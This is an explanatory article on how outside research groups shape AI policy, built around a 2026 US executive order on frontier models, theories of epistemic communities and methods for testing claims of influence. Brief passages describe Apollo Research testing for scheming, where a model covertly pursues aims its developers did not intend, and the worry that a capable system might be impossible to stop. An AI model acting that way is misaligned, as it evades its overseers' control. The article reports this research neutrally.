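# How outside research groups influence AI policy

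## Outside research groups and the decisions they try to change

Outside research groups are organisations that study artificial intelligence (AI) or AI policy and have no legal power to make the decisions they hope to change. They include forecasting nonprofits, laboratories that test AI models for dangerous abilities, think tanks, university centres and campaigns with research staff. Legislators and officials decide what AI developers must do, and the groups supply some of the evidence, wording and people that go into those decisions. Both supporters and opponents often credit the groups with the result, but it is usually hard to establish whether they deserve it. An executive order that President Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026 is a useful first case because reporters found out more than usual about who wanted what.

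The order created a voluntary arrangement for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day. Developers can let federal agencies examine such a model before other selected partners get it, so officials have time to find the security holes it could open. Trump had planned to sign a version of the order on 21 May, and the White House had invited AI executives to the Oval Office for the ceremony, but he called it off. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, compared the two texts and found them nearly identical. The one notable change cut the maximum period of government access from 90 days in the May draft to 30 in the June order.

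Press accounts differ on who cut the sixty days from the window. Fortune (2026) described a last-ditch effort by David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had left his post as Trump's AI adviser in March, and similar calls to the president from Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, whose companies both build advanced models. An unnamed source in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) also credits Sacks with the shorter window. Sources in WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* cast the order as a victory for Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, who revived it with the Treasury secretary and the national cyber director despite Sacks's initial resistance. They said that executives at several of the largest AI firms had warned that the White House could not put off an order forever, and that Trump approved one when he felt that enough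 of the industry would accept 30 days.

These accounts are broadly compatible, with Sacks and his allies shortening the window and Wiles and her allies saving the order. But the Axios source also credits Sacks with keeping the framework voluntary and with the clause in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) that rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Lennett found both features already in the May draft, so if Sacks secured them, he did so before the May phone calls.

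Neither Axios nor WIRED names a research group among the people who drafted, revived or trimmed the order. The only hint of their involvement is that Sacks reportedly dismissed the May draft as "just something doomers wanted", using a mocking name for people who expect catastrophe from AI. His remark implies that they had influence, but he opposed the draft and had good reason to tie it to a faction that Trump disliked. WIRED attributes officials' alarm to the hacking ability of new models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Years of outside research may plausibly have made officials readier to believe that someone could measure such an ability and base a rule on it, but the reporting offers no evidence either way.

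### What counts as influence

A group's influence on a decision is the difference between the actual outcome and the counterfactual, which is what would have happened if the group had not acted. A channel is the route by which something the group supplies (a finding, a person, a draft clause, a test, a forecast, or public pressure) reaches the people who decide.

The cancelled ceremony comes close to showing what would have happened without the phone calls, because the text was written and the guests had been invited. Trump would probably have signed an order with a 90-day window on 21 May, so the calls probably delayed the order by twelve days and shortened the window by sixty. But Axios reported that Trump was not keen on the draft himself, so he might have dropped it after one call, or none.

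If Musk had kept quiet, Sacks and Zuckerberg would still have called and Trump would likely still have cancelled, so on a strict one-at-a-time comparison Musk made no difference. The same may be true of Zuckerberg, yet the three men together probably did make a difference. Research groups are constantly in this position. If six think tanks recommend that developers report serious accidents, taking away any one of them may change nothing, so it makes more sense to ask what difference all six made together. Influence can also be invisible in the final text, as when a researcher persuades an official to drop a bad clause.

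Access, citation and agreement are easier to observe than influence, and people often mistake them for it. Access means that a group can make its case to decision-makers. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit best known for its 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the largest models, sent the White House proposals for its AI Action Plan, including mandatory "off-switches", but the plan published that July did not require them. Citation means that an official document names the group's work. The International AI Safety Report, a scientific review backed by about thirty governments, cites measurements by the testing group METR, but no government has to act on them. Agreement means that officials did what the group wanted, for whatever reason. The institute also proposed export controls, which the Action Plan endorsed, but the US had been restricting sales of advanced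 AI chips to China since 2022.

The most tempting of these substitutes is agreement between a group's views and a policy. In 2024, a bipartisan group of senators published a roadmap for AI policy that included a section on safeguarding against AI risks. In *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, the law professor Kevin Frazier (2024) takes that section as a sign of the AI safety community's influence. He may be right, but senators had heard similar warnings from the heads of AI companies, and he offers no evidence that the section would have been missing without the community's work. He applies a tougher standard to the 2023 call for a moratorium, which drew headlines but "did nothing to slow AI's momentum". By that standard, the community's influence on the roadmap is unknown.

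### What the groups produce

Some outside groups publish forecasts and data. The AI Futures Project writes detailed scenarios of how AI development might go, the best known of which is *AI 2027*. Epoch AI maintains public data on AI models, the computing power used to train them and their scores on standard tests. Officials who want to know how fast AI is advancing have few other sources outside the AI companies.

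Model testers examine the AI systems themselves. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, based on how long those tasks take skilled humans. Apollo Research looks for scheming, meaning that a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. Testers need a developer's permission to test an unreleased model, so they depend on AI companies in a way that forecasters mostly do not.

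Policy researchers study what governments could do. RAND is a large American research organisation that grew out of military planning in the 1940s. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) belongs to Georgetown University, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) began at Oxford, and the Institute for Law and AI concentrates on legal questions. The institute's literature review, *Advanced AI Governance*, sorts the field's output into work that clarifies the problem, work that identifies options (which actors can affect AI governance, by what means, and how others might influence them) and work that recommends particular policies. The review defines the field as "the study and shaping of local and global governance systems", which includes trying to change decisions. It also reports that a significant portion of the field's key work is unpublished, which makes its influence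 harder to trace.

Campaign groups with a research arm also put pressure on policymakers. ControlAI, which started in Britain, asks legislators to support binding rules on the most powerful systems. The Future of Life Institute does some similar campaigning and also writes policy proposals tailored to the reader. In its 2025 submission to the Trump administration, it presented off-switches as a way to protect the presidency from loss of control. These categories overlap. METR has advised developers on their frontier safety frameworks, which is closer to policy work than to measurement. These frameworks are published policies on which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it does when it finds them.

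These groups differ somewhat from lobbyists, who argue a client's case for a fee, because a research group is supposed to reach its own conclusions and explain how it reached them. Bloomberg Law's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026) put AI lobbying in 2025 at a record $130 million. The legal distinction is less clear, since American charities may do a limited amount of lobbying, and the campaigners ask for specific bills. A better test is whether the organisation would publish a finding that hurt its own side.

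Companies differ from outside research groups because they have a financial stake in the rule and because they own the models and can comply or refuse. Trump waited for industry to accept the 30-day window, but he did not need any think tank's consent. Among government institutes, the UK's AI Security Institute tests models much as METR does, but its staff are civil servants who answer to ministers. RAND is harder to classify because it is a private nonprofit that does much of its work under government contract. Philanthropic foundations fund much of the outside groups' work, which raises questions about independence.

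### Four stages of a decision

What a group can change depends on how far the decision has progressed. Policy scholars commonly divide the process into agenda setting, drafting, adoption and implementation, and the June order went through all four stages in public.

| Stage | What officials settle | Channels that mostly act here | The June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda | Which problem needs a decision | Forecasts, test findings, campaigns | Mythos makes AI hacking urgent |
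| Drafting | Wording, thresholds, exceptions | Draft text, briefings, expert staff | A 90-day window, then 30 |
| Adoption | Whether to sign or vote | Public pressure, testimony, private calls | Trump cancels on 21 May, approves on 1 June |
| Implementation | Who does what, and how strictly | Tests, audits, standards, lawsuits | Agencies write a framework and keep it secret |

The stages do not always come in order. The June text went from drafting to adoption, back to drafting and on to adoption again within two weeks. Outside groups are probably weakest at adoption, where the outcome in May depended on a few people who could call the president directly. They have more to offer when officials need to define a dangerous capability or set a threshold, because researchers have knowledge that the officials lack.

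Implementing an order gets less attention than signing it but can matter more. Under this order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", aided by a classified process for measuring their hacking ability, which shuts out testers without a clearance. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August and declined to publish it; the think tank considers the scheme voluntary in name only. *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation, asked Trump on 9 September to release the framework. The letter also asked for an open process in developing it, though officials had reportedly finished the text about a month earlier.

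Officials also have powers that the order does not mention. Within two weeks of the signing, the government barred foreigners from using Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026) called the ban chaotic and thought it might be a preview of how the administration would regulate AI in practice. A group that had spent the spring on the wording of the order would have had no influence over the ban.

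### The main rules at the end of 2026

In the United States, the June order and a set of company pledges make up most of the federal policy on frontier models. The pledges are in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's official term for AI. Leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed it on 29 September. The accord is one page long, and Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) lists its four practices: internal controls on dangerous capabilities, a dedicated team to run them, an external auditor to check them, and an independent board committee to oversee all of this. Researchers outside the companies had proposed third-party audits years earlier.

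The accord had no dates until December. The companies have now agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December 2026. They are to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and will aim to hold a board committee meeting by then. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

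Binding duties come from the states and from Europe. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The largest of these developers must publish a safety framework, and all of them must report critical safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, puts similar duties on large developers from 1 January 2027 and gives them 72 hours to report an incident. The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. It has extra requirements for models that pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes for models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Its timetable gave the European Commission power to enforce these duties from August 2026. These cut-offs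 in training computation are called compute thresholds.

Several federal proposals would override or suspend the state laws. One is a White House legislative framework, which AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an entry in CSET's public archive of AI laws, listed in July as proposed and not enacted. A bipartisan House draft in June would have suspended state AI laws for three years, and a safety group complained in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In September, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), Senate negotiators drafted a bill that would override state laws but also place a duty of care on AI firms and let the federal government stop unsafe releases. After the November midterm elections,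 Smith, in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026), expected the patchwork of state rules to survive, though the new Congress could bring a federal standard.

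## Theories of why governments listen to experts without authority

Long before AI became a policy question, political scientists were asking why officials listen to people with no power over them. The most widely cited answer comes from Peter Haas, an American scholar of environmental treaties. Theories of international politics mostly assumed that governments know their own interests and use whatever power they have to pursue them. Haas (1992), in *Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination*, argued that on complex technical problems governments often do not know their interests. A minister cannot judge whether a country gains from banning an industrial chemical until somebody explains what the chemical does, how fast, and to whom. Whoever explains this has some power over the minister's decision.

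Haas called such people an epistemic community, a network of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge that bears on policy. Its members share values that give them a reason to act. They agree on what causes the problem and which policies would lead to which results. They judge claims by the same standards of evidence, at least among themselves. They also share a policy aim, applying their skills to the same problems because they think people will be better off for it.

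These criteria distinguish an epistemic community from a profession, whose members share knowledge but no particular purpose. Haas wrote that economists as a whole do not qualify, but a school of them, such as the Keynesians, may. An interest group has a purpose, but its members do not necessarily agree on causes. In whaling politics, whale biologists formed an epistemic community, while whaling industry managers and environmental campaigners did not. Haas thought that if findings undermined their causal beliefs, members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the debate, while an interest group would carry on.

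### From uncertainty to institutions

The process Haas described usually begins with a shock, such as a failed policy or a scientific discovery that reaches the news. Officials find that their routines no longer fit the problem, and they may not know which position would serve them politically. They need someone to explain what the data mean and what would follow from acting or waiting, so more raw data alone would not help them much.

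Experts explain to officials the causes of a problem and the likely results of each option, and they point out effects on other issues that officials had not connected with it. They may persuade a government that its interests are different from what officials had thought. They also help write the policy, and they narrow ministers' choices by ruling out some options as unworkable.

A briefing loses its effect when the minister changes jobs, so lasting influence depends on what Haas called institutionalisation. Members of the expert community take posts in ministries, regulators, advisory committees and the secretariats of international bodies, and their approach to the problem becomes the normal one. The number of such posts had grown quickly. The US federal government's scientific and technical staff rose from 123,927 in 1954 to 238,041 in 1983. Adler and Haas (1992), in *Epistemic Communities,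 World Order, and the Creation of a Reflective Research Program*, concluded that a community's influence persists mainly through the institutions it helps to create. Emanuel Adler studied a group of American arms-control experts whose ideas contributed to the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences.

Haas thought that the distribution of power between states, and political structures within them, limit what experts can achieve. He cited John Ikenberry's study of postwar economic planning, in which experts could reach agreement only on matters away from the main political fights. He observed that politics tends to settle a question when the evidence is ambiguous and experts split into factions. Officials may also consult experts only to justify a policy they have already chosen or to share the blame for it, though Haas thought that advisers hired for this purpose sometimes steered the policy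 in a new direction. He did not claim that influential experts are right, since a mistaken view can spread through the same steps as a correct one.

### Rival accounts

Carol Weiss, an American sociologist writing in the late 1970s, found that officials seldom act directly on a study's findings, a practice scholars call instrumental use. More often, research gradually changes how officials understand a problem, and they may never know where the idea came from. Weiss called this enlightenment, and scholars now usually call it conceptual use. Officials also use research symbolically, to defend a decision they have already made. Conceptual use doesn't require a crisis or a united community of experts, since the ideas come gradually from many studies, some of which contradict each other. If Weiss is right, there is usually no single meeting at which a group changed a minister's mind, even when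 the group influenced policy.

John Kingdon, a political scientist who studied how issues rose and fell in Washington, emphasized timing. In his account, problems, proposals and politics develop separately. Specialists refine proposals for years while nobody in power pays attention. Then a disaster or an election opens a policy window, a short period in which a problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide. Someone who has been waiting for that moment pushes the proposal through. Experts do not have to agree for this to happen, and a proposal can fail for ten years and then pass unchanged.

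The audit pledge in the September 2026 accord looks somewhat like this, since the idea was already years old. Under Kingdon's account, the adopted text should follow a proposal that somebody had ready, whereas under Weiss's, officials would have picked up only the general idea that someone independent should check the companies. The accord's text is too short to show which account fits better.

Paul Sabatier doubted that experts stand outside the political contest. He and Hank Jenkins-Smith developed the advocacy coalition framework, in which researchers belong to competing camps along with legislators, officials, journalists and lobbyists. Shared basic beliefs hold each camp together, and evidence rarely changes them. Members revise narrower opinions, such as which policy instrument works best, but usually over a decade or more. On this view, a research group's influence rises and falls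 with that of its camp, and the other side is likely to respond to a strong finding by looking for experts of its own.

In his reported remark about "doomers", David Sacks treated safety researchers as a camp in Sabatier's sense. James Sebenius made the related point, in the same 1992 special issue as Haas, that experts begin with a "natural coalition" of people who already believe them and must bargain with others to turn it into a "winning coalition" (recounted in Dunlop 2011, *Epistemic Communities*).

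Karen Litfin objected that scientific knowledge does not reach negotiators in a neutral form. In *Ozone Discourses*, her 1994 book on the ozone negotiations that Haas had also studied, she argued that intermediaries select and frame the science, and that their framing reflects interests and the politics of the moment. The same measurements can therefore support a call for precaution or a call for more research. If so, agreement among scientists would not be enough to move a government, while a frame that suits the audience might do so on thin evidence. Such a frame can also fail, as the fate of the Future of Life Institute's off-switch proposal suggests.

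Haas had already answered a more general version of this objection. He accepted that social conditions shape expert advice, but denied that they shape all of it in the same way or permanently. His example was the atmospheric scientists who worked for a company with a stake in the ozone question and kept to their scientific beliefs even when these conflicted with the company's immediate economic needs. The disagreement is largely about how often experts do this and whether officials still listen to them when they do.

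### How much agreement a community needs

Claire Dunlop, a political scientist at the University of Exeter, counted about 638 articles, chapters and books in 54 disciplines that cited Haas's essay. Most used "epistemic community" loosely, for any experts who advise a government, and few checked for all four shared beliefs. Dunlop also distinguishes communities that form on their own from those that governments assemble. For example, European leaders who already wanted a monetary union appointed the Delors Committee to work out how to create one. Experts appointed this way can shape how a policy works without having a say in whether it is adopted. In disputes over growth hormones for cattle and a drug that raises milk yields, Europe and the United States each had their own experts, who interpreted the same evidence differently and helped justify opposite policies.

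Dunlop thinks scholars have expected too much of experts by looking for treaties as evidence of their influence. Haas's cases show the most that experts can achieve, and experts usually affect only what officials learn. Officials may update their beliefs on the evidence or come to share the experts' outlook. They may also use experts for political advantage, borrow their prestige, or follow them out of habit. Dunlop would therefore not make policy the primary test of an expert community's influence. This makes influence easier to find, but an official can learn a great deal from a group and still make the decision she would have made anyway.

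Haas defined an epistemic community by what its members agree on, and many later scholars treated a community as either existing or not. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, treats it as a matter of degree and hypothesizes that more cohesive communities are more persuasive. She argues that cohesion depends heavily on professional ties: competitive selection and rigorous training, frequent meetings, shared norms about procedure, and a common culture. People with these ties can disagree on substance and still reach a joint position.

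Her examples come from the European Union. Member states' ambassadors take instructions from their capitals, yet they tend to persuade one another and then persuade their governments to accept the result. When their instructions would break a consensus, senior military officials often skip the meeting and send a deputy to read the instructions out. But these people hold official posts and meet constantly. Outside research groups have to gain access first, so her findings may not apply well to them.

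Cross also plays down the role of crises. She argues that uncertainty is normal in international affairs, and that officials who call for experts after a shock are not necessarily more likely to follow their advice. A group that wants to be heard during a crisis may need to have built its reputation beforehand. Cross also summarises other scholars' findings that experts are more persuasive when they try to shape the early debate, have respected numerical data, face less cohesive rivals, and pursue goals that fit what institutions already do.

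### AI safety against the four criteria

Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues argue that the people working on AI safety do form an epistemic community. Their research, which Ahmed presented at Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, covers four places where the community sustains itself: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They also note that members have spread through technology companies, universities and policy organisations, which gives them a steady voice in debates about AI.

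Their definition is looser than Haas's. It requires shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge, but not shared causal beliefs or a shared policy aim. The paper came out in 2024 in a special issue of the journal *First Monday*. According to Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, the issue's editors think a small group of industrialists constrains what computer scientists can publish. Critics like these have no reason to flatter the safety field, but they may overstate its unity and reach.

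Shared values are the easiest of Haas's criteria to find in AI safety. Ahmed and her colleagues trace the community to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good; longtermism, which gives great weight to the interests of future generations; and the study of existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival. But plenty of people work on making AI safer without holding these views, and the field's boundary is disputed. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that defining the field as any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI conflicts with how safety researchers and organisations think and talk. That definition would include people who study the harms AI does today, such as biased decisions, but many of them regard AI safety as a rival for money and attention.

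Safety researchers mostly agree on the outline of the danger, which is that a very capable system might pursue aims its developers did not intend and that people might be unable to stop it. They disagree enormously about how likely this is. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects estimates of the chance of catastrophe from people who all take it seriously:

| Who | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk | above 95% |
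| Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety | above 80% |
| Paul Christiano, a safety researcher | 46% |
| Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI | 20% |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10–25% |

The numbers are hard to compare, because some people mean extinction and others a permanent loss of power, and many give no date. Haas required agreement about causes, not odds, so the spread does not strictly disqualify the field. But the odds matter a great deal for policy, since someone at 95% has good reason to want development stopped, while someone at 10% might accept better tests instead. Haas suggested identifying a community's members by checking whether their models contain the same key variables and equations. Safety researchers have no common model of catastrophe on which to run this check.

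The field partly invented its own standards of evidence. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk built an intellectual ecosystem separate from academia, and suggests that they may have lost some of academia's strengths along with its drawbacks. Haas asked only that members agree among themselves on how to judge a claim, so a group working outside peer review can still meet his test, though it may find outsiders harder to persuade.

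In a small pilot study, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) examined ten papers on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. Nine seriously discussed their limitations or remaining risks, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside team's attempt to break its central claim. Independent checking is probably uncommon, though Navaie coded the papers alone, and with only ten papers the true share citing such checks could be as high as 28%. Safety researchers also have to show that a disaster will not happen, and they cannot run the experiment that would settle it. It is therefore hard to say what finding should make them withdraw their advice, as Haas expected a true epistemic community to do.

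Most of the field shares the policy aim of getting governments to take severe risks from AI seriously, but its members disagree beyond that. The Future of Life Institute has campaigned for a pause in training, while METR advises companies that continue training. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that the technical community warned about AI before it had built a broad coalition that could turn public anger into political action. In Sebenius's terms, the community has its natural coalition but still lacks a winning one.

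By Haas's strict definition, AI safety is therefore at best a partial epistemic community. It does better on Cross's scale, because the forums and career advice help select recruits and give them a common culture, two of her sources of cohesion. Shared professional norms, another source, are harder to see because researchers seldom check one another's central claims.

### When the wider profession disagrees

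Haas's definition can avoid the disagreement by counting only people who share the beliefs as members of the community, as he did with the Keynesians. But the community then agrees because of how its members were chosen, and officials can still consult everyone else. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at effectively zero. A minister has no easy way to tell which of the three to believe. As Haas described, the decision then becomes political because the experts are split.

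*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) offers one explanation for the split among AI experts. Many of the experts surveyed had little exposure to basic safety concepts, and those who knew least about them were also the least concerned about catastrophe. If learning the arguments makes people worried, then safety researchers are the relevant specialists, and much of the profession is unfamiliar with the arguments. But people who are already worried may be more likely to read about safety, and a single survey cannot establish which explanation is right. A minister who trusts the specialists is assuming that learning the arguments causes the worry.

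A government can also use rival experts to reject advice it dislikes. Dunlop cites Jeremy Youde's study of South Africa, where a "counter-epistemic community" gave a fundamentally different account of AIDS and recommended radically different policies. The comparison with AI is limited because the evidence on AIDS was conclusive and the evidence on future AI systems is not. This leaves more room for honest disagreement about AI, and for a government to choose its experts. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes that one of the main machine learning conferences take on the job of building agreement, which would at least include researchers from both sides.

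### Competition between the great powers

In AI, the best evidence for Haas's last step is the spread of government safety institutes. *Interactive AI and Human Behavior* (2025) credits the AI safety community with the growing number of institutes and the recurring international summits. It attributes this success to practical proposals and to tests that produce numbers, which fits the conditions Cross lists. However, the fact that governments built what the community wanted does not by itself show that the community influenced them.

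The route is easier to follow in China. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), concern about AI safety began with a small group of Chinese scientists in the late 2010s. Prominent Chinese figures then took part in the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain and in a global statement on extinction risk. This made safety a legitimate policy topic, though one that ranked below economic growth. An internationally connected group of policy entrepreneurs then developed a Chinese counterpart to the foreign institutes. This is close to the sequence Haas described, but the body's purpose was to take part in global conversations about AI governance, so it did not necessarily change what Chinese developers must do at home.

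In his thesis *Existential Risk*, Daniel Kalish (2025) applies Haas's theory to the United States and China between 2015 and 2024 to explain why the AI safety community failed to gain lasting influence in either country. He concludes that competition between the two powers sidelined the community even though it had many of the attributes of an epistemic community. The Biden administration was receptive to regulation at first, but political division, pressure to deregulate and a strategic interest in deploying AI eventually prevailed. The Chinese state supported ethical principles for AI and gave some of the experts institutional roles, but it put ideological conformity and national security first.

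This agrees with the limit Haas himself set. But Kalish studied only the two main rivals, so he could not compare them with a country outside the contest. Some of the effects he attributes to competition could equally come from the split among experts or from industry opposition. The European Union, which he did not study, passed binding rules for advanced models in the same period.

His cases also end in 2024, before the laws in California and New York, the founding of the Chinese body, and the American order and accord of 2026. They therefore do not cover American policy's partial return to testing under an administration that had been hostile to regulation. Concern for national security, which in his account pushed safety researchers aside, helped cause that return. Haas expected experts' views to last because the experts themselves would gain posts. The June order instead gave the central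 role to the National Security Agency, so the return to testing does not show that the researchers had regained influence.

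## How a claim of influence is tested

A claim that researchers changed a policy is a claim about cause and effect in a single case. Nobody can rerun the spring of 2026 without the safety groups to see whether the White House would write the same order, so investigators have to infer influence from the evidence left behind. Political scientists and programme evaluators have developed several methods for this, each with its own bias.

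### Why influence is hard to show

Several groups usually push for the same outcome, so their separate effects are hard to distinguish. Dür (2008) points out in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* that a group that seems to have lost may have prevented something worse by offsetting its opponents' lobbying. Conversely, a group whose position voters already share may get credit for the effect of public opinion.

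Visible lobbying is also a poor guide to influence. European officials who draft farm policy probably consider how the farm lobbies will react before the lobbies do anything, so a powerful group may have little lobbying to do. Other groups lobby hard for causes they expect to lose, because doing so attracts new members or satisfies existing ones.

The people who know most about a decision are often unreliable witnesses. Interest groups tend to claim an impact, and officials tend to deny that any outsider influenced them. Research groups have to show their funders results and have little reason to publicise proposals that failed. But Dür notes that groups sometimes play down their influence to avoid provoking a counter-campaign, which is a real concern for AI safety groups in Washington, where "doomer" is an insult. Even honest witnesses misremember, fitting unconnected events into a story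 and reading later knowledge back into earlier decisions.

Researchers add a bias through the cases they choose. Dür observes that case studies concentrate on the decisions that drew the most conflict and publicity. They also tend to begin with a law that passed, and few scholars write about memos that nobody read. Studies of successful campaigns don't show how often the same effort achieves nothing. The choice of cases can also hide influence. For example, a sample of the European Commission's formal proposals leaves out drafts that lobbyists stopped before the Commission adopted them.

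### Tracing the steps

Process tracing is the usual method for a single case. Andrew Bennett and Jeffrey Checkel, who edited a standard volume on it in 2015, describe it as the analysis of evidence about the sequence of events within a case, to develop or test explanations of the outcome. The investigator writes down the causal chain, lists the rival explanations, works out what evidence each step should have left if each explanation were true, and looks for that evidence. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) suggests starting with a timeline, because explaining a change requires an accurate description of each moment along the way.

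The external auditors in the September 2026 accord are a useful test case, because researchers had proposed such audits years earlier. For the proposal to have influenced the accord, someone who helped draft the text must have learned of the proposal and included an auditor because of it. Public evidence shows that the researchers published the proposal and that the companies accepted the auditors, but it doesn't cover the steps in between.

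One good rival explanation is that the accord's drafters drew on corporate law. Since the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, American law has required listed companies to maintain internal controls over their financial reporting and to place their external auditor under a committee of independent directors. The accord also calls for internal controls, an external auditor and an independent board committee, so a drafter who knew corporate law could have written that list without having read any papers on AI.

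| Step | Trace if audit researchers were the source | Trace if accounting law was the source |
|---|---|---|
| Drafters get the idea | AI audit papers or briefings in their files and calendars | Advice from finance lawyers or Treasury staff |
| They write it down | Terms peculiar to AI audits, such as the auditor's access to the model | Terms from accounting, such as internal controls |
| They defend it | Talk of dangers that company tests missed | Comparisons with financial reporting |
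| Companies carry it out | Contracts with AI testing groups | Contracts with accounting firms |

The accord's list of practices favours accounting law as the source, but only slightly, because people who write about AI audits often borrow from accounting too. A researcher may have brought the accounting model to the drafters, in which case both explanations are partly true. In a note he added in 2019, Collier credits the political scientist Sherry Zaks with showing that rival explanations do not always exclude one another. An investigator can treat the combination as a third explanation and look for the evidence it would leave. There should be more evidence when the companies hire their auditors, though their choices may depend mainly on who is available.

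Missing evidence has to be interpreted carefully. Collier teaches the method with the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", in which a guard dog does nothing on the night a racehorse disappears, which suggests that the dog knew the visitor. Similarly, no reporter named a research group among the people who drafted the June order. If a group had been central, some source would probably have mentioned it, so the omission is weak evidence against the groups' influence. But the reporters' sources were talking about people who could telephone the president, and a staff member's use of a think tank memo would not have come up. Dür warns that investigators who insist on evidence for every link tend to underestimate influence, because private lobbying leaves gaps in the evidence.

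### Four tests of evidence

Some traces are much stronger evidence than others. In 1997 the American political scientist Stephen Van Evera sorted them into four tests, based on whether the trace must exist if the claim is true and whether anything else could have produced it. Collier explains what follows from each result.

| Test | If the evidence turns up | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | The claim becomes slightly more plausible | The claim becomes slightly less plausible |
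| Hoop | The claim survives, unproved | The claim is false |
| Smoking gun | The claim is true | The claim becomes somewhat less plausible |
| Doubly decisive | The claim is true and its rivals are false | The claim is false |

David Sacks's reported remark about "doomers" is weak evidence that safety groups shaped the May draft. He was slightly more likely to make it if they did, but he had reason to make it either way.

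The claim that the phone calls in May made the order voluntary can be checked with a hoop test, a condition that must hold if the claim is true. Here, the text Trump planned to sign before the calls must have lacked the voluntary arrangement. The May draft already had it, so the claim fails. The narrower claim that the calls cut the government's access from 90 days to 30 passes the same kind of test, because the May draft allowed 90 days. Passing doesn't prove the claim, since officials might have shortened the period for their own reasons.

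Copied text can be strong evidence of influence. TeachAI, an education initiative, publishes a template for school guidance on AI. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (2026) shows the template alongside the guidance of West Virginia and Utah as an example of copying. Two offices rarely write the same long passage by chance, so if the template came first, the states almost certainly used it, either directly or by copying each other. A state with no matching passages might still have paraphrased the template's ideas. Copying also shows only where the wording came from, and the states might have written similar rules without a template.

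A doubly decisive test of the claim that the calls stopped the May signing would need something like a White House log showing that Trump confirmed the ceremony in the morning, took the calls, and then cancelled for the reasons the callers gave. That would support the claim and rule out the main rival explanation, that he was already going to drop a draft he disliked. BetterEvaluation, a website for programme evaluators, says that they rarely have such evidence. Collier's alternative is to combine weaker tests. In his example, Holmes decides that the horse killed its trainer by eliminating the other two suspects with hoop tests and then collecting several modest clues that fit the horse.

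The test a piece of evidence belongs to can depend on what the investigator knows. In Collier's account, the trainer's odd surgical knife is a smoking gun if such knives are extremely rare and a straw in the wind if they are only uncommon. To classify a phrase shared by two AI policies, the investigator has to know how common the phrase was before either document appeared.

### A worked calculation

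Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, expresses this reasoning in numbers. The investigator starts with a prior, the probability she assigns to a claim before seeing a given piece of evidence. She then estimates how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false. The ratio of the two estimates determines how much she should revise the prior.

In this invented example, a think tank publishes a draft clause that requires developers to report serious AI incidents, and a legislature later enacts such a clause. To test the claim that the draft was the source, an investigator counts five equally plausible sources, including the draft, and gives the claim a prior probability of 0.2.

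She then finds the draft's distinctive wording in the law. She puts the probability of this at 0.6 if the draft was the source, since legislators often rewrite what they borrow, and at 0.05 if it was not. The new probability is the share of all the ways of getting this wording that involve the draft:

(0.2 × 0.6) ÷ (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.12 ÷ 0.16 = 0.75

Later an archivist finds an official draft, older than the think tank's, with the same clause. If the think tank was the source, the investigator gives this find a probability of only 0.1, since the group might have shown its text to officials before publishing it. If the think tank was not the source, the wording must have come from somewhere else, and an official draft is an obvious place, so she gives the find a probability of 0.5.

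(0.75 × 0.1) ÷ (0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.5) = 0.075 ÷ 0.2 = 0.375

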